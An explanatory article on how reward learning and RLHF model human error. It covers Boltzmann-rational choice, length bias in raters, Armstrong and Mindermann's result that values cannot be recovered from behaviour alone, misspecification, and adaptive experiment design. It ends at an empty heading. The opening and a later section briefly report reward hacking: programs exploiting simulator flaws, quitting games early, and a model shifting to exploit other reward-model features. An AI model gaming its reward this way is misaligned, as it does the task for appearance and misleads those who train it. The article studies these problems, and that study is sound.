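# Using adaptive experiments to learn how human feedback departs from rational choice

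## Why learning values from feedback needs a model of human error

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they choose, rate or demonstrate. The system learns a reward function, which scores each outcome or action by how much the person values it. A second algorithm then searches for behaviour that scores highly. Researchers adopted this approach because good scoring rules are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that exploited flaws in a simulator to collect points, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. The scoring rules were close to what the programmers wanted, but they still rewarded these behaviours.

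A reward learner is a system that infers a reward function from people's behaviour, because it can't observe their values directly. People make mistakes, so the system needs an error model, which is an assumption about how a person's values lead to their choices, including mistaken ones. If the error model is wrong, the reward learner records mistakes as values.

The best-known use of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on human comparisons or ratings of their outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs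 one number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers still use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, style and much of what makes an answer helpful.

### From comparisons to scores

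A rater who clicks on "A is better" has supplied one bit of information and no score. The standard way to get from clicks to scores is the Boltzmann-rational model, an error model in which people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in the reward. For two options it reads:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two options, and beta is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person picks the better one. With beta at 1, the person is equally likely to pick either option when the rewards are equal, and picks the better option 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. A beta of zero describes someone who chooses at random, and as beta grows without limit, the chance of error approaches zero (Milli, 2022, *Learning Objective Functions from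 Many Diverse Signals*).

The reward learner fits the reward function by inferring scores from the recorded choices. It starts with provisional scores, uses the formula to compute how probable they make each choice, and adjusts them to make the full set of choices more probable. In Lambert's version, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the penalty is about 2.13, and training moves the scores towards the opposite order. Milli's Bayesian version uses a range of candidate reward functions and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how well it predicted the choice.

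A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only that they prefer A to B. If a rater picks A 60% of the time in one pair and 95% of the time in another, we can also estimate how far apart the options are, because the formula converts the frequency of apparent mistakes into the strength of a preference. These estimates will be wrong if the apparent mistakes have a cause other than the options being close in value.

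The Boltzmann-rational model has a long history in economics and the statistics of paired comparisons, and it remains standard. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and emergency stops. The model is defensible when a researcher knows only that people fall short of the best available reward by some average amount, because Milli shows that it is then the probability distribution that adds no further assumption. But this defence holds only if the researcher knows nothing else about human error, and psychologists know a good deal about it.

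### Noise, bias and heuristics

Noise is error that varies randomly from one choice to the next, with no fixed direction. A shopper who wants the blue toothpaste but occasionally grabs the green tube beside it is making noisy choices. Over a year, the shopper's purchases still show a clear preference for blue, with a few scattered mistakes.

Bias is error that pushes choices in a predictable direction. For example, a commuter who underestimates the walk to the station every morning keeps leaving late, and another year of observations would not cancel out the error.

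A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses only part of the available information. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes the recognition heuristic, in which people who recognize only one of two options infer that it ranks higher, for example by guessing that the city they have heard of is the larger one. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, treat how well heuristics perform as an empirical question, because ignoring information saves effort and the assumptions behind textbook rationality often fail to hold. This is a problem for a reward learner because the same heuristic can produce excellent choices in one setting and consistently bad ones in another.

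The Boltzmann-rational model can represent human error only as noise. As long as beta is positive, it gives the better of two options a more than 50% chance of being chosen, however careless the rater, so it cannot describe a person who picks the worse option most of the time. People do this in the Linda problem, which Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) recall in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Participants read about an outspoken philosophy graduate with a record of activism and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 80% of raters made that choice, a reward learner using the standard formula with beta at 1 would score the wrong answer about 1.4 points above the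 right one. More raters of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Horter and colleagues respond by letting beta vary. A language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the training procedure lowers beta for the suspect ones, which reduces their influence. The models they trained this way preferred biased answers less often. But lowering beta cannot reverse a suspect choice's influence, and someone has to know beforehand which choices to suspect. Human error also varies with the person and the occasion, and one fixed beta averages over that variation. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, points out that a doctor may judge an AI system's recommendations more carefully than a casual user would, and that energy and motivation can change within a single session.

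### A better answer, or a longer one

For example, a rater might compare answer A with a shorter answer B and, over many such comparisons, pick A 88% of the time. If beta is 1, the total pull towards A must be 2 points.

If raters respond only to quality, A is better by 2 points. If they also favor longer responses, A could be better by only 0.5 points, with its extra length adding 1.5 to its effect on the rater. The total is 2 in both cases, so both accounts predict that raters will choose A 88% of the time. A million more comparisons of the same kind would give a very precise estimate of that rate but would not show which account is right.

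Someone now shortens A and lengthens B without changing the substance of either, so that B is longer by as much as A was before. On the quality-only account, the gap is still 2. On the other account, the length effect now works against A, so the gap is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.

| Account | Quality gap | Effect of being longer | Picks A when A is longer | Picks A when A is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
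| Quality plus length | 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 27% |

If the rater picks B in the new question, the odds shift towards the quality-plus-length account by a factor of about 6, because B had a 73% chance under that account and only 12% under the other. If the rater picks A, the odds shift the other way by a factor of about 3.3. An answer to the old question doesn't change the odds. Ten answers to the new question are usually enough to tell which account is right. This difference between questions is the reason to use adaptive experiments, which use the answers so far to calculate what to ask next. They often choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty over its possible answers.

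Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, ran something close to this experiment on practising lawyers. They had a language model produce legal work at three levels of quality, and the better piece was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. They then regenerated the weaker piece in each of 300 pairs, making it longer than the excellent piece by about as many words as it had been shorter, and asked the lawyers who had judged the original pairs to judge again. The excellent piece's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If we put those two rates into the formula with beta at 1, as though they came from a single pair, quality is worth about 0.3 points and length nearly 0.6.

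Those numbers are rough, because only 12 lawyers took part and the 95% interval for the fall runs from 11 to 41 percentage points. Rewriting a memo to make it longer may also make it more useful, so Yang and colleagues decline to call the whole effect a bias. In the original comparisons, a wider gap in length did not detectably raise the better piece's share of wins. The lawyers may have been using a rule of thumb, noticing which piece was longer but paying little attention to how much longer.

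Without an experiment, analysts can try to separate the two influences statistically. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang analysed votes from a public website where people compare anonymous AI answers. They added the difference in length to the formula as a separate term, along with a few formatting features. Length was the dominant style feature, and several models changed rank once the analysis allowed for it. The method depends on strong models sometimes writing short answers, and it cannot rule out a hidden common cause, such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call for randomised trials. The size of the effect also varies with the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a 2026 analysis of human preference data, found that preferred answers were only slightly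 longer on average, so the 1.5 points in the example should not be taken as typical.

A correction based on a guess about human error may replace one mistake with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, because training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting other features that the reward model favoured. They also argue that many reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the sample, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

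### Where better questions stop helping

Swapping the lengths worked because the two explanations made different observable predictions. Some other pairs of explanations always make the same predictions. Suppose a careless rater with strong preferences has a beta of 1 and a reward gap of 2, while a careful rater with mild preferences has a beta of 2 and a gap of 1. The formula multiplies beta by the gap, so both raters pick A 88% of the time. If all their other reward gaps differ by the same factor, their choice probabilities match in every other comparison too, and we can't tell the two raters apart from their choices.

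This hardly matters for ranking one person's options, since doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged. It does matter when a developer pools several raters and wants to know who cares more, and in RLHF, where training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling the reward has the same effect as halving that penalty. Most designers pick a value for beta, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a poor pick can distort the learned reward. Comparisons can reveal changes in beta if the rater's values stay fixed. For example, if a rater picks A 88% of the time in the morning and 73% at night, beta has halved, provided that the rater's values did not change, which the choices alone cannot establish.

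A different kind of question can sometimes reveal preferences that a person's choices hide. Milli studied people who face temptation, using a theory by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer in which a person first decides which options to have available (a "menu") and later chooses among them. Someone might keep biscuits out of the house but eat them whenever they are there. Records of eating cannot reveal that this person would rather not eat biscuits, but asking them to compare menus can ("would you rather have a kitchen with biscuits or without?"). Milli proves that a manageable number of these comparisons is enough, growing in proportion to n² log n for n items. The proof assumes that people foresee their own temptation.

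It also assumes that the decision made in advance expresses the person's values and that the eating is a lapse. That is plausible for biscuits, but every recorded choice would fit equally well if the person's appetite were healthy and the plan to restrict it came from anxiety. A premise like this, about what counts as a value and what counts as an error, is a normative assumption.

The length example also needs a model of human error. Suppose the exchange of lengths shows conclusively that extra words add 1.5 points to an answer's pull. A rater who mistakes length for quality would produce that result, but so would a rater who wants thorough answers and is glad of the extra words. A good reward function should leave out the 1.5 points for the first rater and include them for the second, but both explanations predict the same 27%. An impossibility theorem extends this difficulty to behaviour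 in general. The remaining problem is to work out which questions can separate people's values from their errors, and what no question can separate.

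## What theory says choices alone cannot reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a complete record of a person's behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function, unless the observer assumes something about how the person errs. The paper also argues that a preference for simple explanations, which makes learning possible in many similar problems, does not do so here. Both results concern what is identifiable, meaning recoverable in principle from unlimited data, so they apply to adaptive experiments too.

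### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a policy, a reward function and an error model. The policy specifies the person's action in each situation. The reward function scores each action in each situation, here between −1 and 1. The error model, which they call a planner, turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a reward function and an error model. A pair is compatible with the policy if applying the error model to the reward function gives exactly that policy.

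Observed behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Any reward function can be paired with an error model that does not depend on it and always outputs the observed policy, so the pair is compatible with what was observed.

The error model in the proof is absurd because it describes someone whose values have no influence on what they do. But an observer needs some assumption about people to rule it out, and can't get that assumption from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

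Take someone who eats biscuits every evening and refuses them every morning. Each of these five accounts fits that behaviour perfectly:

| Reward function | Error model | Resulting picture of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows the observed routine whatever the rewards are | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Wants exactly what they do and never errs |
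| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Dislikes everything they do and always errs |
| Positive for good health, negative for harming it | Chooses well in the morning and gives in when tired | Wants to be healthy and lapses every evening |
| The health rewards with every sign reversed | Reverses every sign again, then acts as in the row above | Wants to be unhealthy and lapses every morning |

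Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. In each, one half is trivial and the other repeats the policy. Most people would accept the fourth pair. The fifth is its negation, and an observer can negate any compatible pair in the same way, by reversing the sign of every reward and using an error model that reverses the signs back. Every account of a person's values therefore has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour.

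A system acting for this person might hope at least to limit the harm its ignorance causes. Regret measures that harm as the difference between the reward from the best available policy and the reward from the system's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that, whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. For example, suppose that under one reward function the best policy scores 10, the worst scores 0, and no other reward function allows a wider gap. If the system's policy scores 7, its regret is 3. With every reward reversed, the best possible score is 0 and the system scores −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 whatever policy the system chooses, so one of them is always at least 5, and the system can't tell which reward function is the true one. The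 theorem covers only the worst case and doesn't say how likely it is.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

"No free lunch" theorems show that learning is impossible without assumptions. Favouring simple hypotheses over complicated ones usually solves this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that solution using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

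Suppose that the shortest program for the person's whole policy is a million bits long. Applying the error model in a compatible pair to its reward function gives the policy. If the code for that step takes 100 bits, every compatible pair must be at least 999,900 bits long, because otherwise the pair plus that code would be a shorter program for the policy. A degenerate pair consists of the policy with a little code around it, such as an instruction to give 1 point for whatever the policy does. If the extra code takes 200 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, so it is at most 300 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

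A sensible account of the person is probably longer than the policy, because it has to contain judgements that the policy does not. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The policy contains how much each price moved, but a sensible account must also include what each item was really worth to each person and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about such judgements. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, they got conflicting answers, and some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

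Armstrong and Mindermann label this part of the argument a conjecture, and much depends on it. A standard simplicity rule halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so a hypothesis 300 bits longer is less probable by a factor of 2^300. The degenerate pairs are more probable than the sensible one under this rule only if its extra judgements take more bits to specify than the code around the policy. A referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised a similar objection to a draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), complaining that the constants might be large and that nothing in the draft justified the assumption about extra complexity. The referee found the reply on the second point convincing and expected the central claim to hold, but saw little novelty in the regret bound.

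Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account and every other account takes millions of characters. Program lengths in two languages differ by no more than the length of a translator between them, but a translator can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest item in a list have short programs. They accept that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Designing a special language does little to solve the problem, because the designer would need to know the sensible account beforehand.

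The problem posed by the negated account remains even if the conjecture is false. Reversing the signs twice adds only a few bits in any ordinary description language, so a true account of someone's values and its exact opposite are almost equally long. With a difference of ten bits, a simplicity prior would still give the shorter account about 1,000 times more weight, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the shorter account is the true one.

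Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs remain simple even when the measure includes running time as well as program length. Requiring the reward function and the error model to be about equally complex, as some people suggested to them, would exclude all three degenerate pairs. It would still allow a mixture that treats the person as acting out of habit in half of all situations and as perfectly satisfied in the other half.

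### Why another question cannot settle it

The proofs make the generous assumption that the observer already knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Any question an experimenter might ask is also a situation, so the policy already includes the person's answer. Two compatible pairs therefore predict the same answer to every question, and no question has any expected information gain for telling them apart. A well-designed adaptive experiment reveals the policy sooner, but splitting the policy into values and errors still needs a normative assumption, a term Armstrong and Mindermann introduced for this purpose.

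A hand of poker between Alice and Bob shows how exactly opposite reward functions can lead to the same choice. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. The odds are against that, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and sends the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the two cards.

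We could try to learn what Alice wants from a second hand in which she can see that Bob's cards are weak. She would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this is how we would find out in practice, but they point out that this reading already relies on many normative assumptions. One is that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows. Without that assumption, folding would also fit an Alice who wants the money but loses her nerve when she is sure to win.

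They also consider inferring what Alice wants from how her mind works. If Alice were a computer program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called whenever it exceeded one half, her code would be evidence that she wanted the money. That inference works only if the variables in the code represent what their names suggest, and a brain has no labelled variables.

People routinely judge each other's values and lapses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would let a machine make these judgments too.

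### What becomes identifiable with fewer error models

The theorem covers every possible error model. Researchers who estimate preferences consider far fewer, and how much they can recover about those preferences depends on which models they allow.

Suppose we keep only the Boltzmann-rational model, with an unknown rationality coefficient, beta. Choices then reveal only the product of beta and the reward gap, as the example of the careless and careful raters showed. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) works out exactly what this leaves undetermined for two players in a zero-sum game. The paper writes each payoff as a weighted sum of known features and uses a temperature equal to 1 divided by beta.

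Virk and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing the size of the weights in advance. They prove that play then determines both the weights and the temperature, provided that the features vary enough for different weights to produce different behaviour and the players do not choose uniformly at random. Fixing the wrong size does limited harm. In one simulation, the true size was 5 and the true temperature was 2. An analyst who assumed a size of 10 would double every weight and estimate a temperature of 4, but would still get the relative importance of the features right. The estimated direction of the weights stayed accurate when Virk and colleagues varied the assumed size from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The result holds within the Boltzmann-rational model, so it does not protect against a bias that the model leaves out.

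Choices are harder to interpret when their consequences unfold over time, because the observer must also account for what people believe will happen. Economists study this problem as dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods alongside those of machine learning. The observer doesn't know the rewards, the person's beliefs about where each action leads, or the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. With ten situations and three actions in each, the choice probabilities supply only 20 independent numbers, while there are more than 300 unknowns, most of them beliefs.

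Economists close this gap with assumptions. They start from the same exponential formula behind the Boltzmann-rational model, so the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' choice probabilities gives the difference in their long-run value. They often take the discount factor as known. They then assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match how often things actually happen, and estimate those frequencies from records. This leaves 30 unknown rewards and only 20 numbers to determine them. Finally, they fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation, which removes ten unknowns and leaves 20, as many as the data can determine. For readers of serial fiction, for example, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on the story at zero.

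A wrong anchor doesn't worsen the fit. Rawat and Rust note that an analyst can reproduce any set of choice probabilities perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that people choose it. These rewards are generally wrong, and they can give wrong predictions once the actions' consequences change. This is a serious problem for a reward learner, which people usually want to act in situations its data did not cover.

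The two fields also disagree about what the randomness in choices means. In the economists' model, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random because the observer can't see everything they care about. Some machine-learning methods treat the same randomness as error. Both use nearly the same formula. Whether an unexpected choice is a mistake or reflects some unrecorded taste is a normative question that can't be settled by a good fit to the data.

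If the observer knows the rewards, choices can reveal beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. By also restricting the form of the beliefs, they could estimate how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. Experimenters can set the rewards themselves by paying people. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which a random device such as a die selected one of two bingo cages. Participants saw a few balls drawn from the selected cage and said which cage it was. In some versions a correct answer could earn $10 or $20. If participants wanted the money, their answers showed how they weighed the sample against the odds set by the die. Some gave the sample too much weight and others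 gave it too little. Mu and colleagues could call these answers mistakes because the experimenters had decided what counted as success.

Recovering values and beliefs together requires more variation in the data or stronger assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can identify a person's rewards up to a constant by watching that person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Yao and colleagues showed that an observer can identify both rewards and discount factors by watching experts with different planning horizons. These results favour experiments, because an experimenter can create the second environment. But the reward function must stay the same in both environments, and the observer must know how the person plans.

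### How accurate the error model must be

No error model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Researchers can build models closer to human behaviour, or train a system to learn the error model from data, as Shah and colleagues tried to do, but some misspecification will always remain. It therefore matters in practice whether a small error in the model leads to a similarly small error in the inferred rewards.

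*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of reward learning that works from sequences of actions. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward function at that distance from the true one is about as good as one picked at random.

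Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the Boltzmann-rational model, or a similar one, is safe with a person who departs from it if and only if the person always behaves as the model would predict for some nearby reward function. A wrong rationality coefficient meets this condition because it only rescales the rewards. They also found three other kinds of error that can badly mislead the learner even when very small.

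A small change in observed behaviour can reverse the preference inferred from it. Suppose A is better than B by 0.02 points. With beta at 1, the person picks A 50.5% of the time. If B were better by 0.02, they would pick A 49.5% of the time. A slight flaw in the model or a limited sample could produce that shift of one percentage point. Skalse and Abate accept that this example is not very worrying, since few people have reward functions so close to zero. But they prove that requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem, because large rewards can cancel out over time and leave only a tiny remainder to influence what the person does.

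**A wrong discount factor.** In a simple example, a traveller can go straight to a destination or take a two-step detour. The first step of the detour is worth 0.5 points to the traveller and the second nothing, so the traveller takes the detour 62% of the time. The traveller's discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.91. Under that assumption, rewards of −90.5 for the first step and +100 for the second also fit the traveller's choices, because −90.5 + 0.91 × 100 = 0.5. Under the traveller's own discount factor, the same rewards add up to −90.5 + 0.90 × 100 = −0.5, which makes the detour the worse route. Skalse and Abate prove that a mismatch of any size allows errors like this in nearly every environment.

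**A wrong model of what actions do.** On a slippery grid, someone who tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for any of these three moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching penalties for moving left, the two reward functions produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where people always move as intended, the first rewards moving right and the second punishes it. Again, any difference between the real environment and the assumed one, however slight, can cause a large error.

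These are worst-case results, so a model fails the test if the learner could badly confuse a single pair of reward functions, even if it would do well with nearly all the others. The traveller example works only because the learner allows rewards of −90.5 and +100 for a trip worth half a point. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such reward functions might avoid some of these failures, though researchers would need to be sure they weren't excluding the true one. Using a distribution over likely reward functions could also give more encouraging results. Two of the three examples involve sequences of actions, so they matter more for learning from demonstrations than for one-off comparisons between answers.

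### What an intervention can expose

An experimenter who changes what happens to people after they choose may learn more than one who only watches. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied when this makes a difference. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success that the user doesn't know. The user keeps a running, uncertain estimate of each probability and usually picks the option that looks best, but sometimes tries the others. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

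Biechy and colleagues first consider a static bias, in which the user misreads results at a constant rate. In one example, the user recognises 75% of successes and mistakes 15% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 20% of the time then appears to succeed 27% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 51% of the time. An unbiased user in a world where the true rates were 27% and 51% would see results at the same rates and learn the same things from them. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' choices follow the same probability distribution, however long they are observed. When they trained standard classifiers on simulated choice records to tell the users apart, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

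The theorem depends on the observer not knowing the results. In the same simulations, an observer who could see how often each option succeeded learned to tell the two users apart. So the theorem applies to a system that sees only what people click on, and applies less in a laboratory where the experimenter sets the odds.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In this model, a user who is confident in an option tends to see its failures as successes, which makes the user even more confident. Such a user may stay with an inferior option forever. After 1,000 rounds of one simulation, the biased user's total loss relative to always choosing the best option was 17 times that of an unbiased user. Whether an observer could detect this bias from choices alone is an open question.

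Biechy and colleagues propose testing for the bias by making a favoured option fail several times in a row. Suppose the user begins with the equivalent of five successes and one failure, an estimated success rate of 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate drops to 5 out of 22, or 23%, and the other options look better. A user who sees all 16 failures as successes now has an estimate of 21 out of 22, or 95%, and keeps choosing the option. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is confident enough at the start, a long enough run of failures lets the observer identify the bias from the next choice with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Their formula guarantees this after 260 failures. In simulations with the starting beliefs above, 16 rounds were enough when the observer also dictated the choices, and 27 when the observer waited for the user to pick the option.

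The simulated bias was extreme. With the settings used for those figures, the biased user would initially recognise only about one failure in 3,600. Biechy and colleagues also tried weaker biases and found that the two kinds of user became harder to tell apart. In some cases, 600 rounds were not enough to distinguish them.

The same test can fail completely with a static bias. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, a forced failure looks the same to that user as to an unbiased one. It discourages both equally, so the observer learns nothing from any number of forced failures. If the user does mistake some failures for successes, the test can reveal a difference, but Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how large it would be or which intervention would reveal it best.

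The positive result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer compares just two error models and assumes that the user cares only about success. Someone might also stay with a failing option out of loyalty or habit, or because they suspect that someone is causing the failures, as the observer is in this experiment.

Biechy and colleagues did not run the test on people, and they warn against using it in real products. They expect that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and destroy their trust, and they want a strict ban on fabricated results. Waiting for users to choose the option themselves reduces the number of forced failures but doesn't resolve the questions of consent and transparency. They recommend low-stakes studies in which people have agreed to take part and can check the evidence against their beliefs for themselves. Researchers would also need an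 independent way of knowing the truth, so that they don't label a user biased for holding a correct belief.

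## How an adaptive experiment chooses its next question

Biechy and colleagues worked out their run of forced failures for one particular pair of error models. Researchers often have more candidates than that, and thousands of questions they could ask, so they let a computer do the choosing. Before the experiment starts, the researcher lists the candidate models, gives each a prior probability, and lists the possible questions. Each model must supply a probability for every possible answer to every question. The computer then repeats five steps:

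1. For each question, look up how probable each model makes each answer.
2. Work out how each answer would change the probabilities of the models, and score the question by how much uncertainty it would remove on average.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Update by Bayes' rule: multiply each model's probability by the probability it gave to the answer that came back, then rescale so that the total is 1.
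5. Return to the first step, or stop if one model is probable enough or no remaining question is worth asking.

### Scoring a question in bits

The usual score is the expected information gain:

EIG = H(M) − expected H(M given the answer)

M is the correct model, which the researcher doesn't know. H(M) is the entropy, a measure of the researcher's uncertainty about M. It is the sum of each model's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Two equally likely models give 1 bit, a split of 86% to 14% gives 0.58 bits, and certainty gives 0. The second term is the entropy that would remain after the answer. Because the answer isn't known yet, the computer calculates the remaining entropy for each possible answer and averages the results, weighting each by the answer's probability.

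The rater who picks answer A over the shorter answer B may do so for quality alone (2 points) or for quality plus length (0.5 + 1.5 points). If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, H(M) is 1 bit.

In the original question, under both accounts, the rater has an 88% chance of picking A. If the rater picks A, Bayes' rule multiplies each account's probability by 0.88, and rescaling returns both to 50%. They also return to 50% if the rater picks B. The remaining entropy is 1 bit either way, so the question scores 1 − 1 = 0.

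With the lengths exchanged, the chance of A is 88% on one account and 27% on the other. The calculation then runs:

- The overall chance of A is 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.575, which leaves 0.425 for B.
- If the rater picks A, quality-only rises to 77%, and the remaining entropy is 0.78 bits.
- If the rater picks B, quality-only falls to 14%, and the remaining entropy is 0.58 bits.
- The expected remaining entropy is 0.575 × 0.78 + 0.425 × 0.58 = 0.70 bits, so the question scores 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

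Suppose the rater picks B. The probability of quality-plus-length is now 86%, and the computer uses it to rescore every question. Asking the same question again is expected to give only 0.14 bits of information, because less uncertainty is left to remove. Another B would raise the probability to 97%. An A would bring it back down to 65%, leaving the researcher less certain than before the second question. A single answer can increase uncertainty in this way, although on average an answer never does.

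The computer can also score questions that the researcher didn't single out. The last row of this table assumes that the effect of length grows in proportion to the difference in length.

| Question | Picks A if quality only | Picks A if quality plus length | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer, as in the original | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| Equal lengths | 88% | 62% | 0.07 |
| B longer by the same amount | 88% | 27% | 0.30 |
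| B longer by twice as much | 88% | 8% | 0.54 |

### Telling models apart or measuring one of them

The scores in the table are for discriminating between models. Researchers also use the loop to estimate a parameter within a single model, and the best question for that is usually different.

Suppose we have settled on the quality-only account and want to know whether A leads B by 1 point or by 3. Exchanging the lengths no longer helps, since length has no influence under this account. The original question, which was useless for discrimination, is now worth 0.07 bits, because the chance that A is chosen is 73% if the lead is 1 point and 95% if it is 3. A better question compares A with a third answer, C, which we already know to be 2 points better than B. A then either trails C by 1 point or leads it by 1, so its chance of being chosen is 27% or 73%, and the question is worth 0.16 bits.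 Estimation tends to favour questions whose options are closely matched, while discrimination favours questions on which the theories predict different choices.

In practice, choosing between theories overlaps with estimating parameters, because most theories have parameters. A theory that allows for loss aversion makes no definite prediction about a gamble until someone specifies how strong the aversion is. To choose between theories, the computer averages each theory's predictions over the plausible parameter values, then scores each possible question only by how much the answer would reveal about which theory is right.

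An experiment meant to decide between theories can waste many questions if it chooses them only to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example that we can work through with 100 equally likely hypotheses. Ninety-nine are versions of one theory, and the last belongs to a rival theory. Each question tests for exactly one hypothesis, so the question about the rival is enough to settle which theory is right. A method that only tries to eliminate hypotheses rates all the questions equally, and may go through about 50 others before reaching that one.

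Scoring only the theories also has a weakness, because the loop looks only one question ahead. For a pair of questions, one theory might predict matching answers and the other different answers, while neither predicts what the first answer will be. Either question alone would leave the odds between the theories unchanged and score 0, so the computer may never ask both, even though the two answers together would distinguish the theories. Golovin and colleagues prove that, with n hypotheses, this weakness can make the method need more questions than the best strategy by a factor that grows like n/log n.

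That failure can occur only when answers depend on each other even once we know which theory is right. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016) point out in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* that if each theory's answers are independent, always choosing the most informative question is guaranteed to be near-optimal. The two accounts of answer length meet that condition, since each specifies its parameter values and treats every choice as an independent draw. Theories with unknown parameters don't, because a person's answer to one question is evidence about their parameters and so about their other answers.

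### The edge-cutting criterion

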